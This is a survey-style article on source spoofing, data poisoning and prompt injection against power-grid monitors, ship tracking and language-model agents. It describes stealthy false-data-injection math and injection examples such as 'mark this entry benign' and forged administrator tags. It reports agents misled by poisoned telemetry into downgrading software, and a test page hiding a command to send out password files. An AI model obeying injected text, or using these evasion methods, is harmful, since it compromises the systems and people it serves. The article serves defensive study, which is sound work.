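# Source spoofing and data poisoning against AI monitoring and reasoning systems

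## The systems under attack and the kinds of attack

Many organisations use artificial intelligence to watch things that people cannot watch around the clock and to sift more evidence than people have time to read. A monitoring system reads a stream of data and raises an alarm or reports a state. It may follow voltages in a power grid, track ships by their radio messages or look for intruders on a network. A reasoning system weighs information from several sources to answer a question or to act. Most reasoning systems run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Both kinds of system depend on data that outsiders can often write or alter, so an attacker may be able to steer them without breaking into them.

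Source spoofing makes information appear to come from a source, place or channel other than its true one. Data poisoning corrupts the information itself, either the examples a system learned from (training-data poisoning) or the documents, logs and memories a trained system reads when it makes a decision (input poisoning).

### From a source to a decision

In a power-grid monitor, a sensor at a substation measures a voltage and labels the reading with the sensor's identifier, a timestamp and a location. A communications link carries the labelled reading to a control centre, where software combines it with many others to estimate the state of the grid and raises an alarm if the estimate looks wrong. The control centre also archives the reading, and next year's alarm software may learn from the archive. The same reading can therefore affect two decisions months apart, and unless someone checks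 further, the labels are the only evidence in either case of where it came from.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes the other running example, a language model that reads security logs. Someone sends a request to a company's public web server. The server writes a log entry, a central store gathers entries from many machines, and the model receives a batch of recent ones. It then labels each event, summarises the incident or recommends a response. The company's equipment records the arrival time, but the log also copies the web address in the request, the text naming the browser (the "user agent") and any username tried at the login page, all of which the sender chose.

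The two examples differ most in the access an attacker needs. An attacker has to reach a sensor, a link or a store to falsify a voltage, but can write into a security log just by sending traffic, because servers are designed to record hostile requests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry, the stream of measurements and logs that machines emit about themselves, as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

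### Training, retrieval and agents

Training turns examples into a model. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. For instance, a stretch of network traffic might be marked "attack" or "normal". An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its answers match the right ones as closely as it can make them. Developers of language models first pre-train them on text from across the internet, where the next word serves as the right answer, and then fine-tune them on smaller sets of chosen examples and human judgements.

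Retrieval supplies a trained model with documents at the time of use. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, built an intrusion detector this way. Their software turns a record of network traffic into a short description, then turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar descriptions. It finds the stored records that match best by embedding and shared words, and adds them and their labels to the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model from 2023. Retrieval lets an operator add knowledge without retraining the model, but it also lets anyone else who can write to the store do so.

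An agent is software that calls a model in a loop. The model's output selects an action, such as a search or a command. The software carries out the action and includes the result in the model's next input. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that read telemetry and repair computer systems with little human involvement. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) mentions a harmful repair in which bogus data leads an agent to replace an installed software package with an older, vulnerable version.

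### Five attacks told apart

A little notation helps. Write D for the training set and θ for the parameters that training produces from it, so θ = Train(D). At the moment of decision the system computes

y = f(x, E; θ)

where x is the item under judgement, E is the supporting evidence and y is the output. Every item in D, x or E consists of content and a label recording its origin.

Training-data poisoning changes D and, through it, θ. Input poisoning changes the content of E but not θ. Evasion changes only x. Source spoofing changes an item's label, wherever the item is. Instruction injection places text in x or E so that a language model obeys it as a command.

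| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Access needed | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source spoofing | The label: sender, time, place or channel | At any stage | A way to submit data under a label that nobody verifies | No class of its own |
| Training-data poisoning | Training examples, their answers, or both | Before or during training | Write access to part of the training data, directly or through pages and feeds that developers collect | Data poisoning (.013), with targeted (.024) and backdoor (.023) forms |
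| Input poisoning | Documents, logs or memories that serve as evidence | After training, up to the decision | Write access to something the system reads | For retrieval stores, under indirect prompt injection (.015) |
| Evasion | Only the item under judgement | At the decision | Control of that item | Evasion (.022) |
| Instruction injection | Text that the model reads, by adding a command | At the decision, or earlier in stored text | Control of a user message or of any text in the context | Prompt injection (.018) or indirect prompt injection (.015) |

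An intruder who wants the log analyst to miss a break-in could reword the malicious request until it resembles ordinary traffic, which is evasion. The intruder could also send a hundred other requests whose log entries suggest a routine software test. This is input poisoning, because it changes the evidence around the break-in entry but not the entry itself. Writing "mark this entry benign" into the user-agent field is instruction injection. For the grid monitor, x is the state of the whole network rather than a single entry. Nobody can edit that state directly, and every reading belongs to E.

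*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives the standard formal account of injection. A model's context consists of a system prompt from the developer, a message from the user, and data segments such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow instructions in the system prompt and the user's message and treat the data segments only as data. An attacker can place text in the user's message, which is direct injection, or in a data segment, which is indirect injection. Both can work because language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

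Input poisoning and injection both arrive in text that the model reads, but Apurba and colleagues had to build different defences for them within one detector. In their poisoning attack, the adversary adds records of real attacks relabelled as benign. The embeddings stay the same, so these records come up first when a similar attack occurs, and the model sees near-identical precedents all marked harmless. The records contain no commands, but a check on whether each record's label fits its embedding can catch the mismatch. That check would miss a command appended to a correctly labelled record, so Apurba and colleagues added a separate filter for text that resembles an instruction.

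Spoofing and injection often occur together. Pandey and Bhujang inserted a forged tag naming the security administrator into log fields, followed by a statement that the entry was approved. With no defences, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled 68% of these malicious entries benign. Plain orders to ignore previous instructions never worked. The test used one old model and synthetic logs, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the difference suggests that the forged label mattered more than the command.

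### Where the NIST taxonomy puts them

The most widely used official vocabulary comes from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One half covers predictive systems, which assign classes or numbers, and the other covers generative systems, which produce text or images. The numbers in the table are the taxonomy's identifiers without the prefix NISTAML.

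The document's glossary limits "poisoning" to attacks at the training stage. Other authors use the term more loosely. Apurba and colleagues cite the same document as defining data poisoning to cover "training or inference data", which its glossary does not do. Anyone comparing results on "data poisoning" should check which stage each paper covers.

Input poisoning fits the taxonomy badly. Vassilev and colleagues discuss "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker plants documents in a retrieval store, but they classify it as a technique of indirect prompt injection because both attacks require "resource control", the ability to modify material that the model will take in while running. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead separates the two by mechanism: poisoning places malicious content in the store before retrieval, while indirect prompt injection delivers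 instructions through retrieved content. This distinction is more useful for choosing a defence, because a false document can mislead a model without containing any commands for a filter to remove. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested this with a fabricated dataset that contained no commands. Across three AI research systems, 84% of runs retrieved the dataset, and about half of all runs ended in the false conclusion without any caveat.

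Vassilev and colleagues give source spoofing no class in their index and no entry in their glossary, partly because they leave attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including those on the platforms that host AI systems, to older taxonomies. But they describe attacks that use false origins under several other headings. Under evasion, they describe more than 80,000 attempts in late 2020 to fool ID.me, a face recognition service that state agencies used to check claims for unemployment benefits. Some claimants held up images or videos of other people. Under data poisoning, they describe attackers who buy expired web domains listed in a training dataset and replace the pages. The listed address stays the same although someone else now controls it, so it is a false label in the sense used here.

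Damianakis and Psounis include a class called structural spoofing, for text formatted to look as if it came from a channel with more authority, such as the system prompt. It covers only injected text, so a forged timestamp on a voltage reading falls outside it. They also point out that NIST, the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS and the threat lists of the software-security organisation OWASP each divide the field by a different criterion, and have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

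### Describing an attacker

A claim that an attack works means little without a statement of what the attacker wanted, knew and could touch.

Vassilev and colleagues list four goals an attacker may have. An availability attack stops people from getting timely, reliable service. For example, an attacker might trigger so many false alarms in a grid monitor that operators switch it off. An integrity attack makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as silence during a real intrusion. The third goal is to extract private information, and the fourth, which applies to generative systems, is to bypass restrictions on use. Integrity is the main concern in both running examples, but availability matters too, because a monitor that nobody trusts protects as little as one whose output an attacker controls.

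An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Anything in between is gray-box. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but they show a defender the worst case. They include adaptive attackers, who design their attacks with knowledge of the defence. Authors use these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to rely on the stated assumptions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists prompt injection as gray-box, while Damianakis and Psounis call their attacker black-box even though it knows the general kind of system prompt in use.

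The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker controls, which may be some training examples, their labels, the item being judged, outside resources that the system reads, or the model itself. An attacker who controls one of these may not control the others. For example, someone who uploads files to a malware-sharing service controls the examples, but antivirus software assigns the labels. Researchers call poisoning under this limit "clean-label". A backdoor is a behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. It usually requires control at two points, first to plant the trigger in training and later to present it.

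The attacker in Pandey and Bhujang's study has no credentials or internal access, cannot alter stored logs, and knows only that a language model reads the logs. Apurba and colleagues give their attacker more access, letting it query the detector and write between 1% (20 records in a store of 2,000) and 30% of the records in the detector's store. They treat the low end as a partly compromised threat feed and the high end as a stress test.

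### Three hard cases

Suppose someone posts an accurate report of a substation fault under the grid operator's name. This is source spoofing without poisoning, because the report is true but its stated source is false. It can still do damage, since a reasoning system may give the report more weight than its real author deserves, and someone may use the same name to post a false report the next day. In a subtler version, an attacker records a healthy sensor reading on Monday and sends it on Tuesday with Tuesday's timestamp. A plausibility check will not catch this, because the sensor really did measure that value. The problem is in the reading's provenance, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since.

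Input poisoning can also occur without spoofing. If a technician with valid credentials enters a false reading, or an attacker tampers with a genuine sensor, the source label is accurate but the content is false. A digital signature would confirm only that the right device sent the message. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes a related point about language models: even where a system limits what untrusted sources can cause, it still relies on a classifier's judgement because of insiders and mislabelled sources.

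Logs complicate this case because the web server writes each entry, but whoever sends the request supplies part of the text. The attacks on repair agents exploited this by sending crafted requests that planted misleading telemetry, which led the agents to compromise the systems they managed. The label "from our own server" was correct for the entry but misleading for the fields the attacker had filled in, so logs need provenance for each field.

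In the last case, a forged reading reaches the grid monitor, which uses it, and the control centre archives it. Months later, engineers retrain the monitor on the archive. The reading was source spoofing on arrival, input poisoning when the monitor relied on it, and training-data poisoning once it entered the new training set. Vassilev and colleagues describe this route for detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators retrain these detectors on operating data because plant signals drift, and an attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period can train the detector to miss a later attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify this attack as availability poisoning, although a missed attack better fits their description of an integrity violation.

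The distinction between spoofing and poisoning affects the clean-up. While a spoofed reading serves only as input, deleting it restores the monitor's later decisions. Once the monitor has been retrained on the reading, the reading has influenced its parameters, and the dependable way to remove that influence is to train the monitor again without it.

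## False sensor readings that pass consistency checks

A grid monitor estimates the state of the network from more meter readings than there are unknowns, so the readings have to be consistent with each other. One broken meter usually makes them inconsistent. An attacker who fakes several meters' readings at once can keep them consistent, an attack called false data injection. This is a form of input poisoning, and also source spoofing if the attacker sends the false values under the real meters' identifiers.

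### The residual test and how to get past it

Write x for the state, a list of n numbers. In the simplest model these are the voltage angles at the grid's buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. (A bus's angle is the timing of its alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. Power flows along a line because the angles at its two ends differ.) The m meter readings form a second list, z, and

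z = Hx + e

Here e is small random meter error, and H is an m × n matrix that depends on the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Software at the control centre computes the state that fits the readings best, in the sense of least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

Real estimators give accurate meters more weight, but this doesn't affect the argument below. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the best fit leaves unexplained. The software raises an alarm if the residual is larger than meter error alone would explain. Researchers often set the alarm threshold so that untampered readings cause a false alarm 5% of the time.

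Now let an attacker add a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter, whose 2011 paper is the starting point for most later work, showed what happens if a = Hc for some list c of the attacker's choosing. The new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual, random error included. The estimate is now wrong by exactly c, and the quantity that triggers the alarm has not moved. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, write the same fact as SH = 0, where S is the matrix that turns readings into residuals. Lowering the threshold does not help. The false readings describe a grid that could exist, and the residual measures only how far the readings are from the nearest possible grid.

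### Three meters

Suppose three meters measure two unknowns, x1 and x2, and their sum, x1 + x2. Their readings z1, z2 and z3 fit some state if and only if z3 = z1 + z2, and the length of the residual is |z1 + z2 − z3|/√3. The true readings are (10, 5, 15).

| Readings | What the attacker changed | Estimated state | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 15) | Nothing | (10, 5) | 0 |
| (12, 5, 15) | Meter 1 | (11.33, 4.33) | 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 |
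| (12, 5, 17) | Meters 1 and 3 | (12, 5) | 0 |
| (12, 3, 15) | Meters 1 and 2 | (12, 3) | 0 |

Changing the first meter by 2 creates a disagreement of 2, which least squares spreads evenly over the three meters. If the meters are normally accurate to 0.1, this sets off the alarm. Also changing the third meter by 2 removes the disagreement, because the combined change (2, 0, 2) equals Hc with c = (2, 0).

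An obvious defence is to protect some meters so that nobody can alter them. Protecting only the third meter is not enough, because the attacker can still choose a c that leaves x1 + x2 unchanged. Choosing c = (2, −2) gives the last row of the table, where the total is right but the split between x1 and x2 is wrong. Protecting any two meters prevents undetectable attacks. If meters 1 and 3 are protected, for example, then c1 = 0 and c1 + c2 = 0, so c = 0. The attacker can still falsify meter 2, but that leaves a residual.

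In general, the protected meters must be enough to determine the whole state by themselves, which requires at least n meters, where n is the number of state variables. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard 118-bus test network with 235 state variables and 700 measurements. By this rule, the network's operator would have to secure at least 235 of those measurements.

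### How many faked sensors an estimator can tolerate

Operators often do not know which meters are trustworthy. In that case, recovering the true state despite an attack requires more meters than detecting the attack.

The earlier readings (12, 5, 15) have three equally good explanations: the state is (10, 5) and meter 1 is false, it is (12, 3) and meter 2 is false, or it is (12, 5) and meter 3 is false. The alarm sounds, but the operator can't tell from the readings which meter is false. If a fourth meter measures x1 − x2 and correctly reads 5, the state (10, 5) matches three of the four readings and no other state matches more than two, so the operator can recover the true state.

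Ignoring random error, let s be the fewest meters an undetectable attack must change, which is the smallest number of nonzero entries in Hc over all nonzero c. An operator can always detect q faked meters if q is less than s, and can always recover the state if 2q is less than s. Recovery has the stricter limit because two different states can produce the same readings. If some Hc has only 2q nonzero entries, an attacker can falsify half of those meters when the state is x and produce exactly the same readings as falsifying the other half when the state is x + c.

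Some choice of c always leaves n − 1 meters unchanged, so s is at most m − n + 1. Recovery is therefore impossible in general once more than (m − n)/2 meters are false. When every sensor measures the same single quantity, fewer than half may be false, and the same limit applies to systems that take a vote over text sources. Observing for longer does not raise the limit above one half, because if half the sensors fit one history and half fit another, no one can tell from the readings which is real.

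Grids tolerate far fewer faked meters than the formula allows, because most entries of H are zero. For example, in the simple model, the angle of a bus at the end of a single line affects only the flow on that line and the power entering the network at the line's two ends. With one meter on each of these quantities, s is 3. The operator can then recover from one faked meter, but an attacker who controls all three can change that bus's angle undetected, however many meters the rest of the network has.

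### Attackers who learn the grid from its data

For years the standard reply was that an attacker needs H, the matrix relating the grid's state to its sensor readings, and that utilities guard it. This reply has some merit. Hoque and colleagues varied how much of the network an attacker knew in a 14-bus simulation and found that attackers with partial knowledge did worst, because they injected large, mutually inconsistent changes. The study's residual-based detector caught 99% of naive changes to readings but only 7% of attacks built with full knowledge, which was about its false-alarm rate.

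The simple linear model also makes attacks look easier than they are. Real estimators use the full alternating-current (AC) equations, in which readings depend on products and sines of the state variables. An attack designed with the linear model can set off an AC estimator's alarm. But an attacker who knows the network's AC equations can still avoid detection by choosing a false state and sending the readings that state would produce. Hoque and colleagues shifted one bus's estimated angle by 4° this way, and the alarm statistic averaged 43.6 both before and after the attack.

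An attacker with enough old readings does not need to know H. Genuine readings all lie close to the set of physically possible ones, so a long record of them reveals the shape of that set. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, recovered the shape with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings to a short code and rebuilds them from it. The attacker shifts the code and adds the resulting change in the rebuilt readings to the live ones. An ordinary autoencoder does not work reliably for this, because nothing constrains its output when the code is altered. Xiao and Weng therefore built in the fact, true of every AC grid, that power depends on products of voltages and on the sine and cosine of angle differences, so their network had to learn only the coefficients.

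Xiao and Weng tested this attack on six simulated power networks of 14 to 200 buses, training it on 1,440 past snapshots. At the standard attack size, 95.1% of the false readings passed the residual test. The test's threshold lets through 95% of genuine readings, so it did no better than chance. Tripling the attack size lowered the pass rate to 92.4%. A second detector, a neural network, did slightly worse than the residual test. Their proof that the attack works assumes perfect reconstruction. In the simulations, success fell when they cut the training data to 144 snapshots, and fell sharply when the attacker could alter readings on too few meters.

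Limited access is the more realistic case, and *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for it. The attacker has no map of the grid and can read and alter only the compromised sensors, which make up between 10% and 100% of those installed on a 300-bus network. The false readings passed the usual residual test 83% of the time and distorted the control centre's estimate of where the load was by 22% on average. Detection becomes more likely over repeated snapshots. If snapshots were independent, the attack would pass ten in a row about 16% of the time, compared with 60% for genuine readings at a 5% false-alarm rate.

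An attack can also succeed with only small changes to the readings. Li and colleagues describe directions c for which Hc is nearly zero, so a large error in the state along c changes the readings by less than ordinary meter error. These directions exist because parts of a network are poorly metered, and an attacker can estimate the directions from past data.

### Detectors that look beyond the size of the residual

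An attacker can evade a classifier trained on examples of attacks. Hoque and colleagues trained one on the 14-bus network, and it scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.33 once the attacker searched for false states that it rated as harmless. The more interesting proposals of 2026 look for something specific that the attacker gets wrong.

A neural network trained to reproduce sensor readings with the least squared error learns to output averages. It cannot predict the random error in each meter, so its forged readings contain too little noise. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) used this to build a test that needs little extra computation. It uses the usual alarm statistic but raises an alarm when the value is abnormally small as well as when it is abnormally large. Against three kinds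 of deep-learning attack on 14-bus and 118-bus power networks, the two-sided test detected 89% to 99% of attacks, while the standard test detected at most 5%. False alarms stayed near 4%. With messier kinds of meter noise, detection of one of the attacks fell to between 70% and 88%.

The two-sided test looks like a simple improvement that operators could adopt now, but it covers only one family of attacks. The forgeries in that study replaced the real readings. An attacker who adds Hc to the real readings keeps their noise, so the statistic does not change in either direction. Xiao and Weng's attack also adds a learned change to live readings, so the two-sided test would probably miss most of it. Liu, Wu and Liu also did not test an adaptive attack, in which the forger puts realistic noise back in.

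The operator also has a map of the network, which an outsider may lack. The angle differences around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero, which constrains the flows on those lines. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, use these loops to identify patterns of readings that are impossible on the network, even without exact line properties. They prove that a set of the shortest possible loops gives the smallest estimation error and report that the method detects learned attacks on networks of 14 to 118 buses.

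The method can catch only attackers who have learned the grid imperfectly, because a perfect Hc satisfies every loop condition. The attack in the paper also seems easy to detect. It adds a multiple of the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the readings. By the paper's own definition of S, the residual consists of this error, so adding more of it makes the residual grow, contrary to the paper's argument that the residual test cannot detect it.

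Defenders can also compare each state estimate with the recent trend. A false state that appears suddenly stands out, so a patient attacker introduces it slowly. Hoque and colleagues compared two tests on such slow ramps. The trend test forecasts the next estimate from recent ones and adds up the forecast errors. The pattern test measures how far the current estimate is from all the combinations of voltages and angles that occur in normal operation. The table gives the share of attacks each test detected, with 50 trials at each ramp speed and thresholds set for about 5% false alarms.

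| Drift per step | Trend test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Trend test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The pattern test detects slow attacks better because it responds to the accumulated error, regardless of how fast that error built up. It still missed half of the slowest attacks on the larger network. An attacker could also evade it by coordinating false readings across many buses so that the false state resembles a normal grid at a different level of demand. The simulations used synthetic loads, and real demand may be less regular.

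Monitoring the communications network instead of the readings helps only with cruder attacks. On recorded traffic from real and virtual substations, a detector that used message headers and timing caught 87% to 98% of attacks that blocked or replayed messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that altered reported values. The detector did not read the message body, which contains those values.

### False positions at sea

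Ship tracking has the same weakness, with fewer physical constraints to check readings against. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, each carrying a message about the satellite's orbit and clock. Civilian GPS signals have a public format and contain nothing to prove that a satellite sent them. They are also very faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with an imitation, and the receiver then computes whatever position the imitation implies.

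On a ship, the receiver feeds the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that broadcasts the ship's identity, position and speed. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on all vessels above 300 gross tons. If the receiver gives a false position, AIS broadcasts it under the ship's true identity, so a tracking service that verified the sender would find nothing wrong.

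In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (September 2026), Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues published the first global measurement of GPS spoofing of ships, using AIS data from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They first checked each ship separately, flagging positions on land, speeds above 60 knots, and positions more than 5 km from where its previous motion would have taken it. They counted an episode only when at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour were implausible, and found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships. They then kept only places where several ships sent implausible reports at the same time, because a false GPS signal affects every receiver in range, while a faulty transmitter affects one ship.

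This left 31 hotspots. Raymaker and colleagues classify 13 as spoofing corroborated by outside reports, 9 as new finds with a distinctive pattern, and 9 as only suggestive. The strongest piece of evidence comes from the *MSC Antonia*, a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its displayed position jumped to a false track. In January, other ships' displayed positions had jumped to the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place. All 31 hotspots reappear when the 5 km limit is set anywhere from 2 to 10 km, but the counts of affected ships are much less robust. For the Gulf of Mexico, they range from 13 to 1,196, depending on how strict the definition is.

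*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on ships jumping together. Its public tool searches a live AIS feed for implausible jumps, then compares ships in pairs. It reports an event only if two ships were within about 10 km of each other at one end of the jump and within about 10 m at the other. Such closeness suggests spoofing because receivers locked to the same false signal compute nearly the same position, and ships do not stop 10 m apart by accident. From December 2025 to February 2026, the tool repeatedly found such events near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk and the Black Sea ports. Ships in Haifa harbour appeared at an airport in Jordan, where Raymaker and colleagues had found ships off Gaza appearing a year earlier.

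This check treats agreement between ships as a sign of attack, whereas grid operators find agreement between meters reassuring. It works because the spoofers in these regions seem to make little effort to hide. Raymaker and colleagues say they would miss any displacement under 5 km, any episode under half an hour and any attack on a single ship, so their estimate is a lower bound. A careful attacker could lead one ship off course gradually, like the slow ramp in the grid.

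Faulty data can also be mistaken for spoofing. SeaSpoofFinder reports many events around Amsterdam that recur daily and include jumps to Africa, and Winkel and colleagues treat them as probable data faults. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, describe two common faults: ships that share an identifier, and relays that resend old messages with new timestamps. After removing these from about 966 million messages in Korean waters, they were left with 48 events that looked like spoofing and 98 that looked like jamming, in which ships stop reporting positions.

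The two ship studies treat jumps along a single axis differently, which bears on the new hotspots. In the Gulf of Mexico, Raymaker and colleagues found almost 200 ships jumping due north, south, east or west at the same time, some across thousands of kilometres, and graded this as newly identified spoofing. SeaSpoofFinder discards such jumps because an error in one transmitted coordinate can produce them. Raymaker and colleagues also found the event in a second, public feed, which makes a fault at one data provider unlikely, but the case remains one of the less certain ones. Five of the nine "new" hotspots are in the group Raymaker and colleagues label Baltic, where Winkel and colleagues cite earlier reports and field observations. The claim that spoofing is widespread near conflict zones does not depend on any of these cases.

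### What signal authentication fixes

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a free authentication service for its civilian signal since July 2025. Each satellite sends its usual message with a short code computed from the message and a secret key, then releases the key some seconds later. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives, then checks that the code matches. It also checks that the key belongs to a chain that leads back to a value Galileo has digitally signed. A forger cannot compute the right code until the key is public, and by then the receiver no longer accepts messages under that key. The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock, or an attacker could feed it old messages.

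Galileo's authentication service proves that the orbit and clock data came from Galileo, but not when the signal left the satellite, which a receiver needs to know to calculate its position. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them a moment later with the authentication codes intact. In the simplest version, each receiver in range computes the position of the attacker's recording antenna. Authentication rules out invented messages and makes spoofing harder, but receivers still need other checks, such as the direction a signal comes from or a comparison with radar. It also does not protect receivers that do not support it, or prevent jamming.

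A ship's crew can also falsify its position when the satellite signal is genuine, because the falsification happens between the receiver and the radio. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that probably falsified their own AIS reports. One was the tanker *Hyperion*, which appeared to be inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normally. Switching AIS off would have alarmed insurers and ports, and a false track draws less attention.

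## Text that a language model takes for a trusted source

Ship-tracking software reads a vessel's identity and position from fixed fields in an AIS message, so it won't read a position, even a false one, as another ship's identity. A language model's input has no such fixed fields, so the model has to infer where each message or record begins and who wrote it. An attacker who can influence that inference can spoof a source even if every official label is correct.

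### One stream divided by labels

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's messages, tool results, and its own earlier answers and reasoning as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The software around the model uses role tags to divide this sequence into messages. Each message starts with a marker and the name of a role, such as "user" or "tool", and ends with another marker.

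The vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give text authority according to its role. A provider's system prompt outranks a developer's, which outranks the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. Lower-ranked text should not override higher-ranked text, however forcefully it is worded.

Under this scheme an agent can safely read a hostile web page if three things hold:

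- The labels are correct, so text from the page always sits inside tool tags.
- The model perceives the labels, meaning that its internal representation of the page's text marks it as tool output.
- The model acts on the labels, using the page as information and never obeying it.

Software can guarantee correct role labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the markers are special tokens that only the surrounding program can insert. If an attacker types the same characters into a web page, the program converts them into ordinary text tokens. The model should then be able to identify the labels easily, because it only has to look back to the latest special token and read the role name after it. A two-layer network could do this.

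But ordinary training doesn't force a model to use that method. In training conversations, user messages sound like requests and tool results look like data, so a model that guesses roles from style is right almost every time. A text's style fails to match its label mainly when someone is trying to deceive the model.

Tests suggest that a message's role label, such as "system" or "user", has limited influence on which instructions a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed and changing only how each instruction arrived. In one comparison, an operator's policy came first, either in the real system message or in a user message that labelled it as the operator's policy. When the task was to choose a tool or a file to write to, the policy prevailed less often in the real system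 message than in the imitation. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with step-by-step reasoning on or off. Order also mattered a great deal, as the first of two conflicting lines in the same message won 72% to 95% of the time.

Nobody was attacking these models, and their replies do not show the cause. A model might misread the system tag, or it might read the tag correctly and give it little weight. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the model's internals.

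### Measuring who seems to be speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a role probe to measure which role a model assigns to text. A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token. Training a role probe on real conversations would not work, because user text has both user tags and a user's style, and the probe could learn either.

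Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in five different sets of tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical across the five versions, so only the tags could tell the probe which was which. Random filler text kept the position of a passage from giving its role away. For a token t with activations h, the probe outputs a probability for each role, and the probability of "user" is the token's Userness:

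Userness(t) = P(user | h)

Toolness, Systemness and Assistantness work the same way.

The probes were not trained on conversations, but they still identified the roles in one. In a correctly tagged exchange about growing tomatoes, the assistant's text in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, averaged 96% Assistantness. With all the tags removed, it averaged 92%. When Ye and colleagues wrapped the whole exchange in user tags, the assistant's text still averaged 92% Assistantness and only 1% Userness.

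In the test closest to an attack on an agent, researchers put real users' messages from 200 conversations inside tool tags and tested four open models. If the tags alone determined whether a model took text as coming from a user or a tool, Userness would fall to about 0% and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
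| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

This is good evidence that these models represent "tagged as user" and "written like a user" in overlapping ways. The probe could not have learned about style from its training data, so its response to style must come from the model. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model seems too strong, because userness fell by 3 to 12 points under the tool tags. A probe also measures only one projection of the activations, and information about the true tag could survive in another.

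Position can mislead a model as well as style. In gpt-oss-20b, Systemness depends mostly on how early a token comes. When Ye and colleagues moved a correctly tagged system prompt to the hundredth token of a scrambled conversation, its Systemness was only about 5%, while untagged text at the start came close to 100%. This may help explain why real system tags had so little effect in Laddha and colleagues' comparison, where the imitation also came first.

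### From confusion to obedience

A high Userness reading matters only if it changes what an agent does. Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages. Each page contained a hidden command to send a file of passwords and keys to an outside server. The command's wording never changed, but the text around it came from 212 templates. Some templates identified the speaker in plain words, others imitated the message markers of various models, and a control group used irrelevant filler.

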